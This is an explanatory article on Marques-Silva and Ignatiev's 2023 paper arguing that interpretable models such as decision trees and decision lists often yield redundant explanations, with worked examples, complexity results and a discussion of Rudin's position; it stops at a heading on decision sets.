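# "No silver bullet: interpretable ML models must be explained" (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023)

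## What does the paper claim, and what is its quarrel with Cynthia Rudin?

*No silver bullet: interpretable ML models must be explained* is an article by the computer scientists João Marques-Silva, then at the IRIT laboratory in Toulouse, and Alexey Ignatiev, then at Monash University in Melbourne. It appeared in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 April 2023. The article belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning (ML) research that tries to give people usable reasons for a model's predictions.

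The models in the title are classifiers, which take the values of a fixed number of features (such as a patient's age and the result of a blood test) and return a class, such as "ill" or "healthy". Many machine-learned classifiers are black boxes, too complicated for anyone to follow. Others are simple enough in form that people expect to understand them, and researchers call these interpretable models. This expectation matters in practice because some researchers recommend interpretable models for decisions about bail, credit and medical treatment. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that the expectation is wrong in one respect. Someone who inspects an interpretable model can often state a correct reason for a prediction, but the reason will tend to include conditions that make no difference. They conclude that finding a reason without such conditions calls for algorithms with logical guarantees.

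### Trees, lists and sets

The article deals with three families of model, and one simple lending policy can illustrate all of them. A lender approves a loan (class 1) if the applicant has a steady income (x1 = 1) and no missed payments (x2 = 1), and otherwise refuses it (class 0).

In a decision tree, each internal node tests one feature and has branches for that feature's possible values, and each end point gives a class. In the lender's tree, the first node tests x1. If x1 = 0, the applicant is refused, and if x1 = 1, the branch leads to a second node that tests x2, whose value determines the decision. To classify an applicant, one follows the single path that matches the applicant's values.

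A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules. The first rule whose condition holds "fires" and fixes the class:

```
IF x1 = 0 THEN 0
ELSE IF x2 = 0 THEN 0
ELSE 1
```

The last line has no condition of its own. It gives the right answer only because the rules above it have already dealt with everyone the lender refuses. A decision set does away with the order:

```
IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 1 THEN 1
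IF x1 = 0 THEN 0
IF x2 = 0 THEN 0
```

Here a reader can take each rule by itself, but the rules might contradict one another or leave a case uncovered. If the first rule were just "IF x1 = 1 THEN 1", an applicant with a steady income and a missed payment would receive both classes. The same applicant would receive no class if the original set lacked its third rule. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev know of no rigorous method that guarantees a decision set without either fault, so most of their analysis concerns trees and lists.

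### Rudin's argument and her definition

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a leading advocate of interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, attacked the practice of building a black box and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite the journal version, Rudin (2019), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2019.

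Her main objection is that the second model cannot be completely faithful to the black box, because if it agreed with the black box everywhere, one could use it instead. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust either model. Even near-perfect agreement on predictions does not show that the two models use the same features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race played a part in it, and accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

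People put up with black boxes largely because they believe that accuracy requires them. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, where simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced the rules, which form a decision list, a type of model the 2023 article covers. In Rudin's own work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while the ability to interpret results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements. She also hypothesises that many datasets admit a large set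 of different models with nearly equal accuracy, and that such a set probably contains an interpretable one.

Rudin argues that interpretable models avoid the problem of unfaithful explanation because they provide "their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev dispute this claim.

Rudin holds that "there cannot be an all-purpose definition" of interpretability, since the notion varies with the domain. Usually, she says, an interpretable model is "constrained in model form", either to make it useful to a particular person or to make it respect what people already know about how the domain works. That knowledge can include physical limits, causal or generative structure, additivity, and monotonicity (the prediction may only rise as a given feature rises). For structured data, she adds, sparsity (a small number of terms or conditions)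 is often a useful measure of interpretability, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

She has kept to this account. The slides of a later talk, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2021), repeat the wording under the label "My technical definition". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes domain-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. It counts a sparse decision tree as *fully* interpretable because people can understand its full calculations. None of these versions requires that a person be able to extract a minimal reason for a single prediction.

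Zachary Lipton (2016) had already complained, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that papers kept announcing interpretable models even though interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018, he asked that anyone claiming interpretability first give a specific definition of it. One candidate he discussed is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Trees and rule systems do not automatically qualify, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lipton also noted that a very large tree can have a short path from its first node to an end point, so a person may be able to follow one prediction without grasping the whole model.

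Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite Lipton and conclude that people are unlikely to agree on a definition of interpretability. They ask instead what a person can learn from the model about one prediction.

### Sufficient sets and two kinds of explanation

Write κ for the function that the model computes. An instance is a particular input v = (v1, …, vm) together with the class c that the model predicts for it. Someone asks why the model predicted c, and the answer is to take the form of a set X of features. Call X a *sufficient set* if holding its features at their values in v forces the prediction, whatever the remaining features are:

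∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

The x in this formula ranges over every possible input, including inputs not in the training data. A sufficient set therefore gives a rule without exceptions. For the lender, {1} is a sufficient set for any applicant without a steady income, and the rule is "if x1 = 0, then refuse".

Sufficiency alone is cheap, because the set of all features always has it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore define an *abductive explanation* (AXp) as a sufficient set that is irreducible, so that dropping any member destroys sufficiency:

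X is sufficient, and for every j ∈ X, the set X \ {j} is not sufficient

Testing the removal of one feature at a time is enough. A sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, so if no single removal leaves a sufficient set, no larger removal will either. A set of 20 features therefore needs only 20 checks, although it has more than a million subsets. An algorithm can start with all the features, try to drop each in turn, and keep only those it cannot drop. For some models, though, each check is a hard problem.

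An AXp is irreducible, but it may not be the smallest one. Suppose a model predicts 1 when x1 = 1 or when x2 and x3 both equal 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), both {1} and {2, 3} are AXps, even though the second has twice as many features.

A refused applicant may be more interested in why the model did *not* return the other class. The answer to this is a *contrastive explanation* (CXp), an irreducible set Y of features such that changing only those features can change the prediction:

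∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

The lender's rule, x1 AND x2, gives the following explanations, with the numbers in braces standing for features:

| Applicant (x1, x2) | Prediction | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| (0, 1) | 0 | {1} | {1} |
| (1, 0) | 0 | {2} | {2} |

The successful applicant met both conditions and would have been refused if either had failed. The applicant who met neither was refused for two reasons, each enough by itself, and would have to change both features to get the loan.

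The last two columns determine each other. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave one of those sets unhit. In the first row, {1, 2} is the only minimal set that hits both {1} and {2}, while the minimal sets that hit {1, 2} are {1} and {2}. The second row shows the same relation with the columns exchanged.

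This holds for every classifier of the kind the article considers. If a sufficient set X shared no feature with some CXp Y, one could hold X fixed and change the prediction by varying only Y, which contradicts the sufficiency of X. So every sufficient set hits every CXp. Conversely, suppose a set H hits every CXp but is not sufficient. Then varying the features outside H can change the prediction, so those features include a CXp that shares no feature with H, which is a contradiction. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the CXps, and the AXps are the minimal ones. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and two co-authors proved this duality in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, and later algorithms use it to list a prediction's explanations.

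Rudin's own text comes close to the first of these definitions. In an appendix, she imagines a model that refuses a loan if any one of perhaps hundreds of conjunctions is true, for example "at least one recent delinquency AND high percentage of delinquent trades". The lender needs to show the client only one true conjunction, which is "a defining reason" for the refusal regardless of the rest of her credit history. That conjunction is a sufficient set, but it may not be an AXp, because it can include a feature that isn't needed. If the model refuses when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and also when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, then x1 = 1 is enough for a refusal, yet both conjunctions also mention x2.

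### The comprehensibility test

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev propose *comprehensibility* as a measure of how interpretable a model is. A model is comprehensible if a person can find an AXp by inspecting it, without automated analysis. The set of features the person finds must be sufficient for the prediction and irreducible. It is harder to meet all these demands at once than to meet some of them. A person can always name all the features, but that set may be reducible, and if an algorithm removes the unnecessary ones, the person hasn't found the AXp by hand. The lender's model is comprehensible because anyone can see the answers in the table. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev base their case on larger models. For trees, they argue that the natural answer, the tests along the branch that an instance follows, can include many conditions that the prediction doesn't need.

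Marques-Silva and Ignatiev insist on irreducibility because of Occam's razor and because they expect people to relate far better to a rule with two conditions than to one with five. This is plausible, but they did not test it on human readers. They acknowledge that an irreducible set can still be too long for a person to take in, and they point to other research on that problem.

The test counts against Rudin only if an interpretable model ought to let a person answer "why this prediction?" in the strict sense above. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev infer this requirement from the view, which they attribute to her and to the textbook author Christoph Molnar, that an interpretable model is its own explanation. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, makes the stipulation more openly, equating interpretability with the succinctness and irreducibility of explanations.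 In the 2019 article, Rudin is concerned with whether an explanation matches what the model computes, and a branch of a decision tree does match it, even when some of its tests are unnecessary for the prediction.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev grant that there are still good reasons to use interpretable models, such as decision trees and decision lists, in high-risk domains. One reason is that algorithms can compute rigorous explanations for them quickly. The time needed to find one AXp for a decision tree grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding one for a decision list is computationally hard in the worst case, but existing tools are efficient in practice. The quarrel is therefore narrower than the article's title might suggest. Both sides favour simple models for some serious purposes, but they disagree about whether looking at such a model is enough to explain its predictions.

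The article is part of Marques-Silva's longer case for logic-based explanation. *Disproving XAI Myths* lists intrinsic interpretability as the first of three myths. The other two are trust in explainers that ignore a model's inner workings and trust in Shapley values, which use game theory to score each feature's contribution. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) contrasts the logical approach with popular heuristic tools such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which don't guarantee correct output, and argues that high-risk uses need that guarantee. Rudin also distrusts after-the-fact explanation, but her objection about faithfulness applies to approximations of a model, whereas an AXp is a statement about the model itself that holds for every input.

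## Why is a path through a decision tree not the shortest reason?

An instance's path explanation is the set of features tested on its path through the tree. These features are always sufficient for the prediction, because every input with the same test results reaches the same end point, or leaf, but some of them may be unnecessary. In the lender's tree, an applicant with a steady income and a missed payment goes through both tests, so the path explanation is {1, 2}, although the only AXp is {2}. The income test is on the path only because it comes first.

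Nobody needs an algorithm to see that. The main example in Marques-Silva and Ignatiev is a larger tree from a paper that Rudin herself co-wrote. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, presented an algorithm, OSDT, that looks for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate on the training data + λ × number of leaves

where λ is the penalty for each leaf. They wanted small, accurate trees for uses such as credit scoring and criminal justice, so the example comes from people who were trying to make trees interpretable. Their formula penalises the size of the whole tree, however, and not the length of the explanation for any one prediction.

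### The tic-tac-toe tree

The data are finished games of tic-tac-toe, and class 1 means that X has won. Each feature equals 1 if X holds a particular square: the centre (x1), top left (x2), bottom right (x3), bottom left (x4) or top right (x5). OSDT's tree has eight leaves and classifies 83% of the boards correctly. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, set out its structure:

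```
x1 = 1: class 1
x1 = 0:
    x2 = 0:
        x3 = 0: class 0
        x3 = 1:
            x4 = 1: class 1
            x4 = 0:
                x5 = 1: class 1
                x5 = 0: class 0
    x2 = 1:
        x4 = 1: class 1
        x4 = 0:
            x5 = 1: class 1
            x5 = 0: class 0
```

Take the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), where X holds the two right-hand corners and none of the other three squares. Its path runs through all five tests and ends in class 1. Yet x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 are enough. To check this, one holds those two values and lets the other three features vary:

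| x1 | x2 | x4 | Features tested on the way | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x1, x2, x4, x5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x1, x2, x4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | x1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x1 | 1 |

Neither condition can be dropped, because changing just x3 or just x5 to 0 in the original input gives class 0. So {3, 5} is an AXp (the only one), and three of the five features on the path are redundant.

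It is easier to see why if one rewrites the tree as a formula. The tree predicts a win for X exactly when

x1 = 1 OR ((x2 = 1 OR x3 = 1) AND (x4 = 1 OR x5 = 1))

X needs the centre or one corner from each diagonal. The two right-hand corners lie on different diagonals, so they meet the second condition by themselves. The other three tests all gave 0, which does not favour a win for X. They are on the path only because an input with a 1 at any of them would have taken a different branch.

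Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think that most people could not find {3, 5} by looking at the tree. They did not test this, but a mistake in the 2022 paper gives it some support. For the input (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), where X holds all four corners, Izza and colleagues report that "careful analysis" yields the AXps {2, 4} and {3, 5}. The formula gives two more, {2, 5} and {3, 4}, because any corner from one diagonal forms an AXp with any corner from the other.

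The rest of the tree is less extreme. The next table gives, for each path, the AXp that uses only features on that path, and the number of the 32 possible inputs that follow it:

| Path | Class | AXp | Redundancy | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1=1 | 1 | {1} | 0% | 16 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=0 | 0 | {1, 2, 3} | 0% | 4 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=1 | 1 | {2, 4} | 33% | 4 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=1 | 1 | {3, 4} | 50% | 2 |
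| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | {2, 5} | 50% | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | {1, 4, 5} | 25% | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | {3, 5} | 60% | 1 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | {1, 4, 5} | 40% | 1 |

Six of the eight paths contain unnecessary conditions, but only 12 of the 32 inputs follow those paths. If all inputs were equally likely, the average redundancy would be about 15%. Short paths tend to cover many inputs and have few conditions to remove, so the share of paths with redundancy can make a tree look worse than it is for most inputs.

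Every test in this tree matters for some input, and Hu and colleagues point out that their algorithm, OSDT, never makes a split whose two leaves have the same class. But a test that the tree needs can still make no difference to a particular input that goes through it.

Such a test can also mislead. Izza and colleagues analyse a small tree that predicts reoffending from prior offences, age and juvenile crimes. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend, and the path includes the condition "no juvenile crimes". That condition makes no difference, because two or three prior offences and an age of 25 or under are enough for the prediction. But someone who read the path as a list of reasons might conclude that a clean juvenile record had counted against the defendant.

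### Redundancy that better training cannot remove

One might hope that a better learning algorithm would find a tree without this fault. Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions no such tree exists, and that a path can have m features where an AXp has one. Their example is the function

x1 OR x2 OR … OR xm

which gives class 1 if at least one feature is 1. Suppose a tree tests the features in order and stops at the first 1. For the input (0, 0, …, 0, 1), the path contains all m tests, although xm = 1 is enough for the prediction. With 20 features, 95% of the path explanation is redundant.

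Testing the features in a different order does not avoid this. Whichever feature comes first, a value of 1 determines the class, but a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer feature. The branch where every value is 0 must therefore test all m features. If the last feature tested is 1 instead, the path leads to a leaf of class 1 and has m tests, but its AXp has size one. Every tree that computes the function, even the smallest, has such a path.

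This is a worst case. When the tree tests the features in order, half of all possible inputs stop at the first test, where the path has no redundancy, and only one in 2^m follows the longest path to class 1. People would also find this tree easy to explain, since they can see that each 1 leads straight to class 1. So the theorem shows that the path is not a reliable way to read off an AXp, but it does not show that a person could not find one another way. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev state that their results on trees assume that the path is the answer a person would give.

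A path can be longer than the shortest reason because several reasons can apply to the same input, but the input follows only one path. For example, an input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 has two AXps, {1} and {2}. If the tree tests x1 first, this input reaches a leaf right after that test. The path that ends with x2 = 1 must therefore also contain x1 = 0, even though x2 = 1 is sufficient for the prediction by itself.

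Some decision trees have no redundant paths. Izza and colleagues show that this is true of a tree if and only if the conditions on every path form a *prime implicant* of the class at its leaf, which means that together they guarantee that class and none of them can be dropped. For example, a tree for "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1" has no redundant paths, because every path tests both features and both are needed to determine the class.

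They also put the result in terms of formulas: the tree must correspond to a minimal formula for each class, written as an OR of ANDs, with no superfluous term or condition. When Marques-Silva and Ignatiev repeat this in 2023, they leave out the word "minimal" and state only the "if" direction. Taken at its word, their version would clear every tree of redundancy, since one can always write a class as an OR of the paths that lead to it. Nor is it enough that the function has *some* minimal formula. The formula x1 OR x2 OR … OR xm has nothing to spare, but its terms overlap, so they cannot be the paths of a tree. (Minimal formulas return in a 2025 proposal from Rudin's group, which uses them in place of paths.)

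Izza and colleagues argue that trees without redundancy are extremely unlikely in practice. However, in their own results, a tree with 61 paths for a dataset of handwritten digits has no redundant paths.

### Finding an AXp by dropping one feature at a time

Removing the superfluous features is easy for a computer. The same three researchers had already given a fast method in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), along with the finding that paths can contain irrelevant conditions even when the tree itself cannot be simplified. The 2022 paper has a simpler variant:

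1. Fix every feature on the path at the values that the path allows, and leave all other features free.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Go through the tree from the top. Where a node tests a free feature, follow every branch. Where it tests a fixed feature, follow only branches that agree with the fixed values.
4. If this leads to a leaf with a different class, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
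5. Do the same for each remaining feature. Those still fixed at the end are an AXp.

For the tic-tac-toe input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), freeing x1 first opens the branch x1 = 1, which ends in class 1, so x1 can stay free. Freeing x2 as well opens the lower half of the tree, where x4 = 0 and x5 = 1 again lead to class 1, so x2 can also stay free. Freeing x3 makes the class 0 leaf at x3 = 0 reachable, so x3 must be fixed again. Freeing x4 opens only leaves of class 1, so x4 can stay free. Freeing x5 opens leaves of class 0, so x5 must be fixed again. The features that remain fixed are {3, 5}.

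One pass over the features is enough, because a feature the algorithm had to restore early on will still be necessary at the end. Each feature requires at most one trip through the tree, so the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. For trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool, removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, while learning a tree took 70 seconds.

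If all the features start out fixed, including those not on the path, the order of freeing them can determine which AXp results and how long it is. Finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The procedure is also a problem for the comprehensibility test, because a patient person could carry it out with a pencil on a tree with five features. If that counts as inspection, small trees are comprehensible after all. If it doesn't, the test needs a limit on how much work inspection may involve, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev do not give one.

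### How much redundancy do real trees have?

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in decision trees learned from 67 public datasets with two tools. Interpretable AI (IAI) is designed specifically to learn interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six tests. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is an older program that tends to grow deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI trees and 46.9% of those in ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature. These paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI.

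The share of redundant paths varies widely between datasets. In the IAI tree for a dataset of car evaluations, 86% of the paths were redundant and they covered 89% of the possible inputs, while for a bank's marketing data only 5% of the paths were redundant. Izza and colleagues also tabulate 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and all of them have at least one redundant path, although most have fewer than ten leaves.

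Deep trees gave the most striking reductions. In an ITI tree for thyroid data, one path had 40 tests, but its AXps had only five or six features. Part of that drop is probably because ITI trees often test the same feature several times on one path, while an AXp lists each feature once.

For the 2023 article, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reused data and trees from this earlier work but measured something closer to what a user would meet. They took every instance in each dataset, found the set X of features on its path, and ran a redundancy checker to obtain an AXp X′ inside X. The redundancy of the path explanation is then

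100% × (|X| − |X′|) / |X|

where |X| is the number of features in X. A path with five features and an AXp of two scores 60%. Because X′ need not be the smallest AXp, the true room for shortening may be larger. They did this for ITI trees and for IAI trees with depth limits of six and eight, and recorded the minimum, average and maximum for each dataset. (They also ran a version for decision lists.)

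For many datasets the minimum redundancy was zero, so at least one instance had a path explanation with no redundant features. Other instances had path explanations with 80% to 100% redundancy. Redundancy can reach 100% only when the tree gives every input the same class, so that no feature matters.

The figure of about 60% that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report for IAI is the highest average for any one dataset. They do not give a mean over all the datasets, so we cannot infer from it how much of a typical IAI path is superfluous. ITI's highest dataset average was even higher. The experiment shows that path explanations from widely used tools can be very redundant, and that on some datasets they are very redundant for the average instance, but the summary figures do not show how common this is.

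Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also give a medical example, from decision trees that Ghiasi, Zendehboudi and Mohsenipour proposed in 2020 for diagnosing coronary artery disease. The longest paths in one of these trees have 19 conditions. On one such path, which ends in a diagnosis of the disease, at least 10 of the 19 are redundant, so a doctor would need at most nine to know why the tree gave that diagnosis. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions in a medical explanation could draw a physician's attention away from the symptoms that matter, though neither paper tests this with physicians.

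Marques-Silva and Ignatiev explain in a footnote that they could not get the tree in a form that a program could analyse, so they inspected it by hand. They found that at least ten of the explanation's 19 conditions could be removed, but they could not report an AXp.

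## Can a person read the reason off a list or set of rules?

The condition of the rule that fires in a decision list may not be sufficient for the prediction, whereas a path through a tree is always a sufficient set, even when it is too long. A list can still look easier to explain than a tree, because the rule that fires has a condition, which is sometimes the explanation. For example, when the lender's list refuses an applicant with a steady income and a missed payment, the rule that fires is "IF x2 = 0 THEN 0", and {2} is the AXp.

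### An earlier rule could fire instead

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show this with a list of six rules and a default:

```
1. IF x1 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN 1
2. ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1 THEN 0
3. ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 1 THEN 1
4. ELSE IF x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1 THEN 0
5. ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 0 THEN 1
6. ELSE IF x6 = 1 THEN 0
   ELSE 1
```

For the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), rule 1 does not fire and rule 2 does, so the class is 0. The condition of rule 2 gives the obvious reason, {2, 4, 6}, but these features do not guarantee class 0. If x1 and x3 both change to 1, rule 1 fires first and the class becomes 1. A correct reason must also include something that keeps rule 1 from firing.

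Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore propose a procedure that a person could carry out by hand:

1. Take all the features in the condition of the rule that fires.
2. For each earlier rule that predicts another class, add the first feature in its condition whose value stops it from firing.

The result is always a sufficient set, because it keeps any earlier rule with a different class from firing. Here the result is {1, 2, 4, 6}, which is also irreducible. Without x1, rule 1 could fire. Without x2, x4 or x6, rule 2 could fail, and rule 3 would then give class 1 if x3 were 1.

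So the procedure finds an AXp in this case. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev find a different one by blocking rule 1 with x3 instead of x1. This gives {2, 3, 4, 6}, in which x2 is superfluous because rule 4 gives class 0 when x3 = 0 and x4 = x6 = 1, even if rule 2 fails. Removing x2 leaves {3, 4, 6}, which has one feature fewer than the procedure's answer. Someone who stops reading at rule 2 can't know that x3 is the better choice.

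The procedure does fail on another input to the same list. If all six features are 0, rule 5 fires and the class is 1. (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev discuss this input too, but they mistakenly write that the default rule fires and that the prediction is 0.) The procedure takes x1 and x3 from rule 5, x2 from rule 2 and x4 from rule 4. Half of that set is redundant, since {1, 4} is enough. The procedure also misses a shorter reason. All three rules for class 0 require x6 = 1, so {6} is an AXp by itself. A person might well notice this by looking at the list without following a fixed procedure.

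### Later rules matter too

The next example from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev has seven rules:

```
1. IF x1 = 1 AND x3 = 1 THEN 0
2. ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x5 = 1 THEN 0
3. ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x4 = 1 THEN 1
4. ELSE IF x1 = 1 AND x7 = 1 THEN 0
5. ELSE IF x4 = 0 AND x6 = 1 THEN 1
6. ELSE IF x4 = 0 AND x6 = 0 THEN 1
7. ELSE IF x2 = 0 AND x6 = 1 THEN 1
   ELSE 0
```

For the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), rule 3 fires and the class is 1. The procedure takes x2 and x4 from rule 3 and adds x1 to block the first two rules. But x4 is unnecessary. If it changed to 0, rule 3 would fail, rule 4 would fail because x1 = 0, and either rule 5 or rule 6 would still give class 1. The remaining set, {1, 2}, is an AXp, and finding it requires reading past the rule that fired. So does finding {1, 6}, another AXp for this input, which depends on rules 5 and 7.

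In the published list, rules 5 to 7 have "or" where the version above has AND. The "or" must be a misprint, because the published answer {1, 2} is correct only with AND. With "or", every input that reached rule 5 would satisfy either that rule or rule 6, since x6 is either 1 or 0. Then x1 = 0 would be sufficient alone, and feature 2 could be dropped from the answer.

Some redundancy comes from lists that are longer than they need to be. In another of the article's examples, the rule that fires has five conditions although two are enough, but the whole list computes only x1 AND x2, the lender's policy. A learning algorithm that penalised length would score a shorter equivalent list higher.

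Lists can avoid redundancy that trees cannot. Every tree for x1 OR x2 OR … OR xm has a path with m tests and an AXp of size one. A list for the same function needs one rule per feature, "IF x1 = 1 THEN 1", "ELSE IF x2 = 1 THEN 1" and so on, with 0 as the default. The hand procedure gives an AXp for every input to this list. If rule 5 fires, it returns {5}, because the earlier rules all predict the same class and don't need blocking. If the default fires, it returns all m features, all of which are necessary.

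### What is proved and what is conjectured

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conjecture that for any manual method fixed in advance, someone could construct a list on which its explanations contain superfluous features. They do not prove this, and it is false if the amount of work is unlimited, since a person with enough time could check every possible input and always find an AXp, which has no superfluous features.

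If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the conjecture follows from an earlier theorem for procedures whose number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the list. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) proved in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an AXp for every decision list unless P = NP. Any polynomial-time procedure that always gives a sufficient set must therefore give a redundant one in some cases. The theorem concerns only the worst case, so we can't infer from it whether the procedure would fail on a list of five rules or only on one of five thousand.

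For "why not?" questions, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether a list's prediction can be changed at all is NP-complete. They conclude that it is unrealistic to expect people to answer such questions by inspection.

One half of the proof is easy: given a changed input, anyone can run the list and see whether the class is different. For the other half, they start from satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of 0s and 1s makes a formula true, where the formula consists of clauses joined by AND. A clause might be (a OR NOT b OR c), which is false only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. A rule can test for exactly that combination. They turn the formula into a list with one additional feature, z. In slightly simplified form, it is:

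```
IF z = 1 AND clause 1 is false THEN 0
ELSE IF z = 1 AND clause 2 is false THEN 0
...
ELSE IF z = 1 AND clause n is false THEN 0
ELSE IF z = 1 THEN 1
ELSE 0
```

An input with z = 0 gets class 0. To get class 1, an input must have z = 1 and make every clause true. The prediction can therefore change exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to decide whether it can change would also solve SAT.

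The proof is correct but has little bearing on the questions users ask. If the formula has no solution, the list predicts 0 for every input, so the answer is "no" only for constant classifiers. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's definitions exclude these, and Marques-Silva remarks in *Disproving XAI Myths* that a constant classifier would be useless. For any other classifier the answer is "yes", because changing enough features can turn any input into one that gets another class. In practice, a single training example that the list puts in another class is enough to show this.

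What a refused applicant wants to know is *which* features to change, and finding an irreducible set of them (a CXp) remains hard even when some change is obvious. To see this, take a SAT formula and a starting input with z = 0 and clause 1 false, and use this list:

```
IF every feature differs from the starting input THEN 1
ELSE IF z = 1 THEN 0
ELSE IF clause 1 is false THEN 0
...
ELSE IF clause n is false THEN 0
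ELSE 1
```

The starting input gets class 0, and changing every feature clearly gives class 1. If the formula has no solution, this is the only way to get class 1, so the only CXp contains all the features. If the formula has a solution, class 1 can be reached without changing z, so the full set can be reduced. A method that always found a CXp would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding a smallest change is also NP-hard for lists.

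Trees are easier in this respect. An algorithm can go through the leaves that predict other classes, list the features that would have to change to reach each one, and discard any set of features that contains a smaller set. This takes polynomial time, although Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think it is too much for most people to keep track of.

### Redundancy in lists learned from data

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also measured redundancy in decision lists, using the same kind of experiment as for trees. The lists came from CN2, a well-known rule-learning algorithm from 1989. As with the trees, redundancy varied widely between instances, and the paper does not report a mean over all datasets. The highest average for any one dataset was about 50%, compared with 60% for Interpretable AI's trees.

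The explanations in this experiment may have been longer than the hand procedure requires. That procedure blocks only the earlier rules that predict another class, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write that in the experiment they added a feature for each preceding rule. If the program did this, it included features that only blocked rules with the same prediction, which are never needed. On the list for x1 OR x2 OR … OR xm, this would turn an explanation with one feature into one with m.

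The lists they measured came from the 2021 study, in which Ignatiev and Marques-Silva split each of 72 datasets in five ways and trained 360 lists, with between 6 and 2,055 rules each. In a footnote, they explain that they considered newer methods for learning sparse lists, including one from Rudin's group, but left them out because they accept only binary data and produce lists with "a couple of rules", which were not of interest for testing an explanation algorithm. That was reasonable in a study of computing speed, but it means that the 2023 redundancy figures do not cover the short lists that Rudin recommends, and few people would expect to understand the longest lists they do cover.

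To test whether a set of features is sufficient, a program writes a formula stating that these features keep their values but no rule for the predicted class fires. It then runs a SAT solver, which searches for solutions to the formula. If there are none, the set is sufficient. The largest formulas had nearly four million clauses, but the program still found every AXp and CXp for every instance within the limit of 30 minutes per list. In the 2023 experiment, checking an explanation for redundancy took a small fraction of a second.

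Removing redundancy did not always leave a short reason. In the 2021 study, the average length of an AXp ranged from 1 to 15.8 features, while the average for CXps never exceeded 2.8. For these lists, CXps, which answer "why not?", were usually shorter than AXps, which answer "why?". CXps are still hard to find in theory.

### When a set of rules can be read directly

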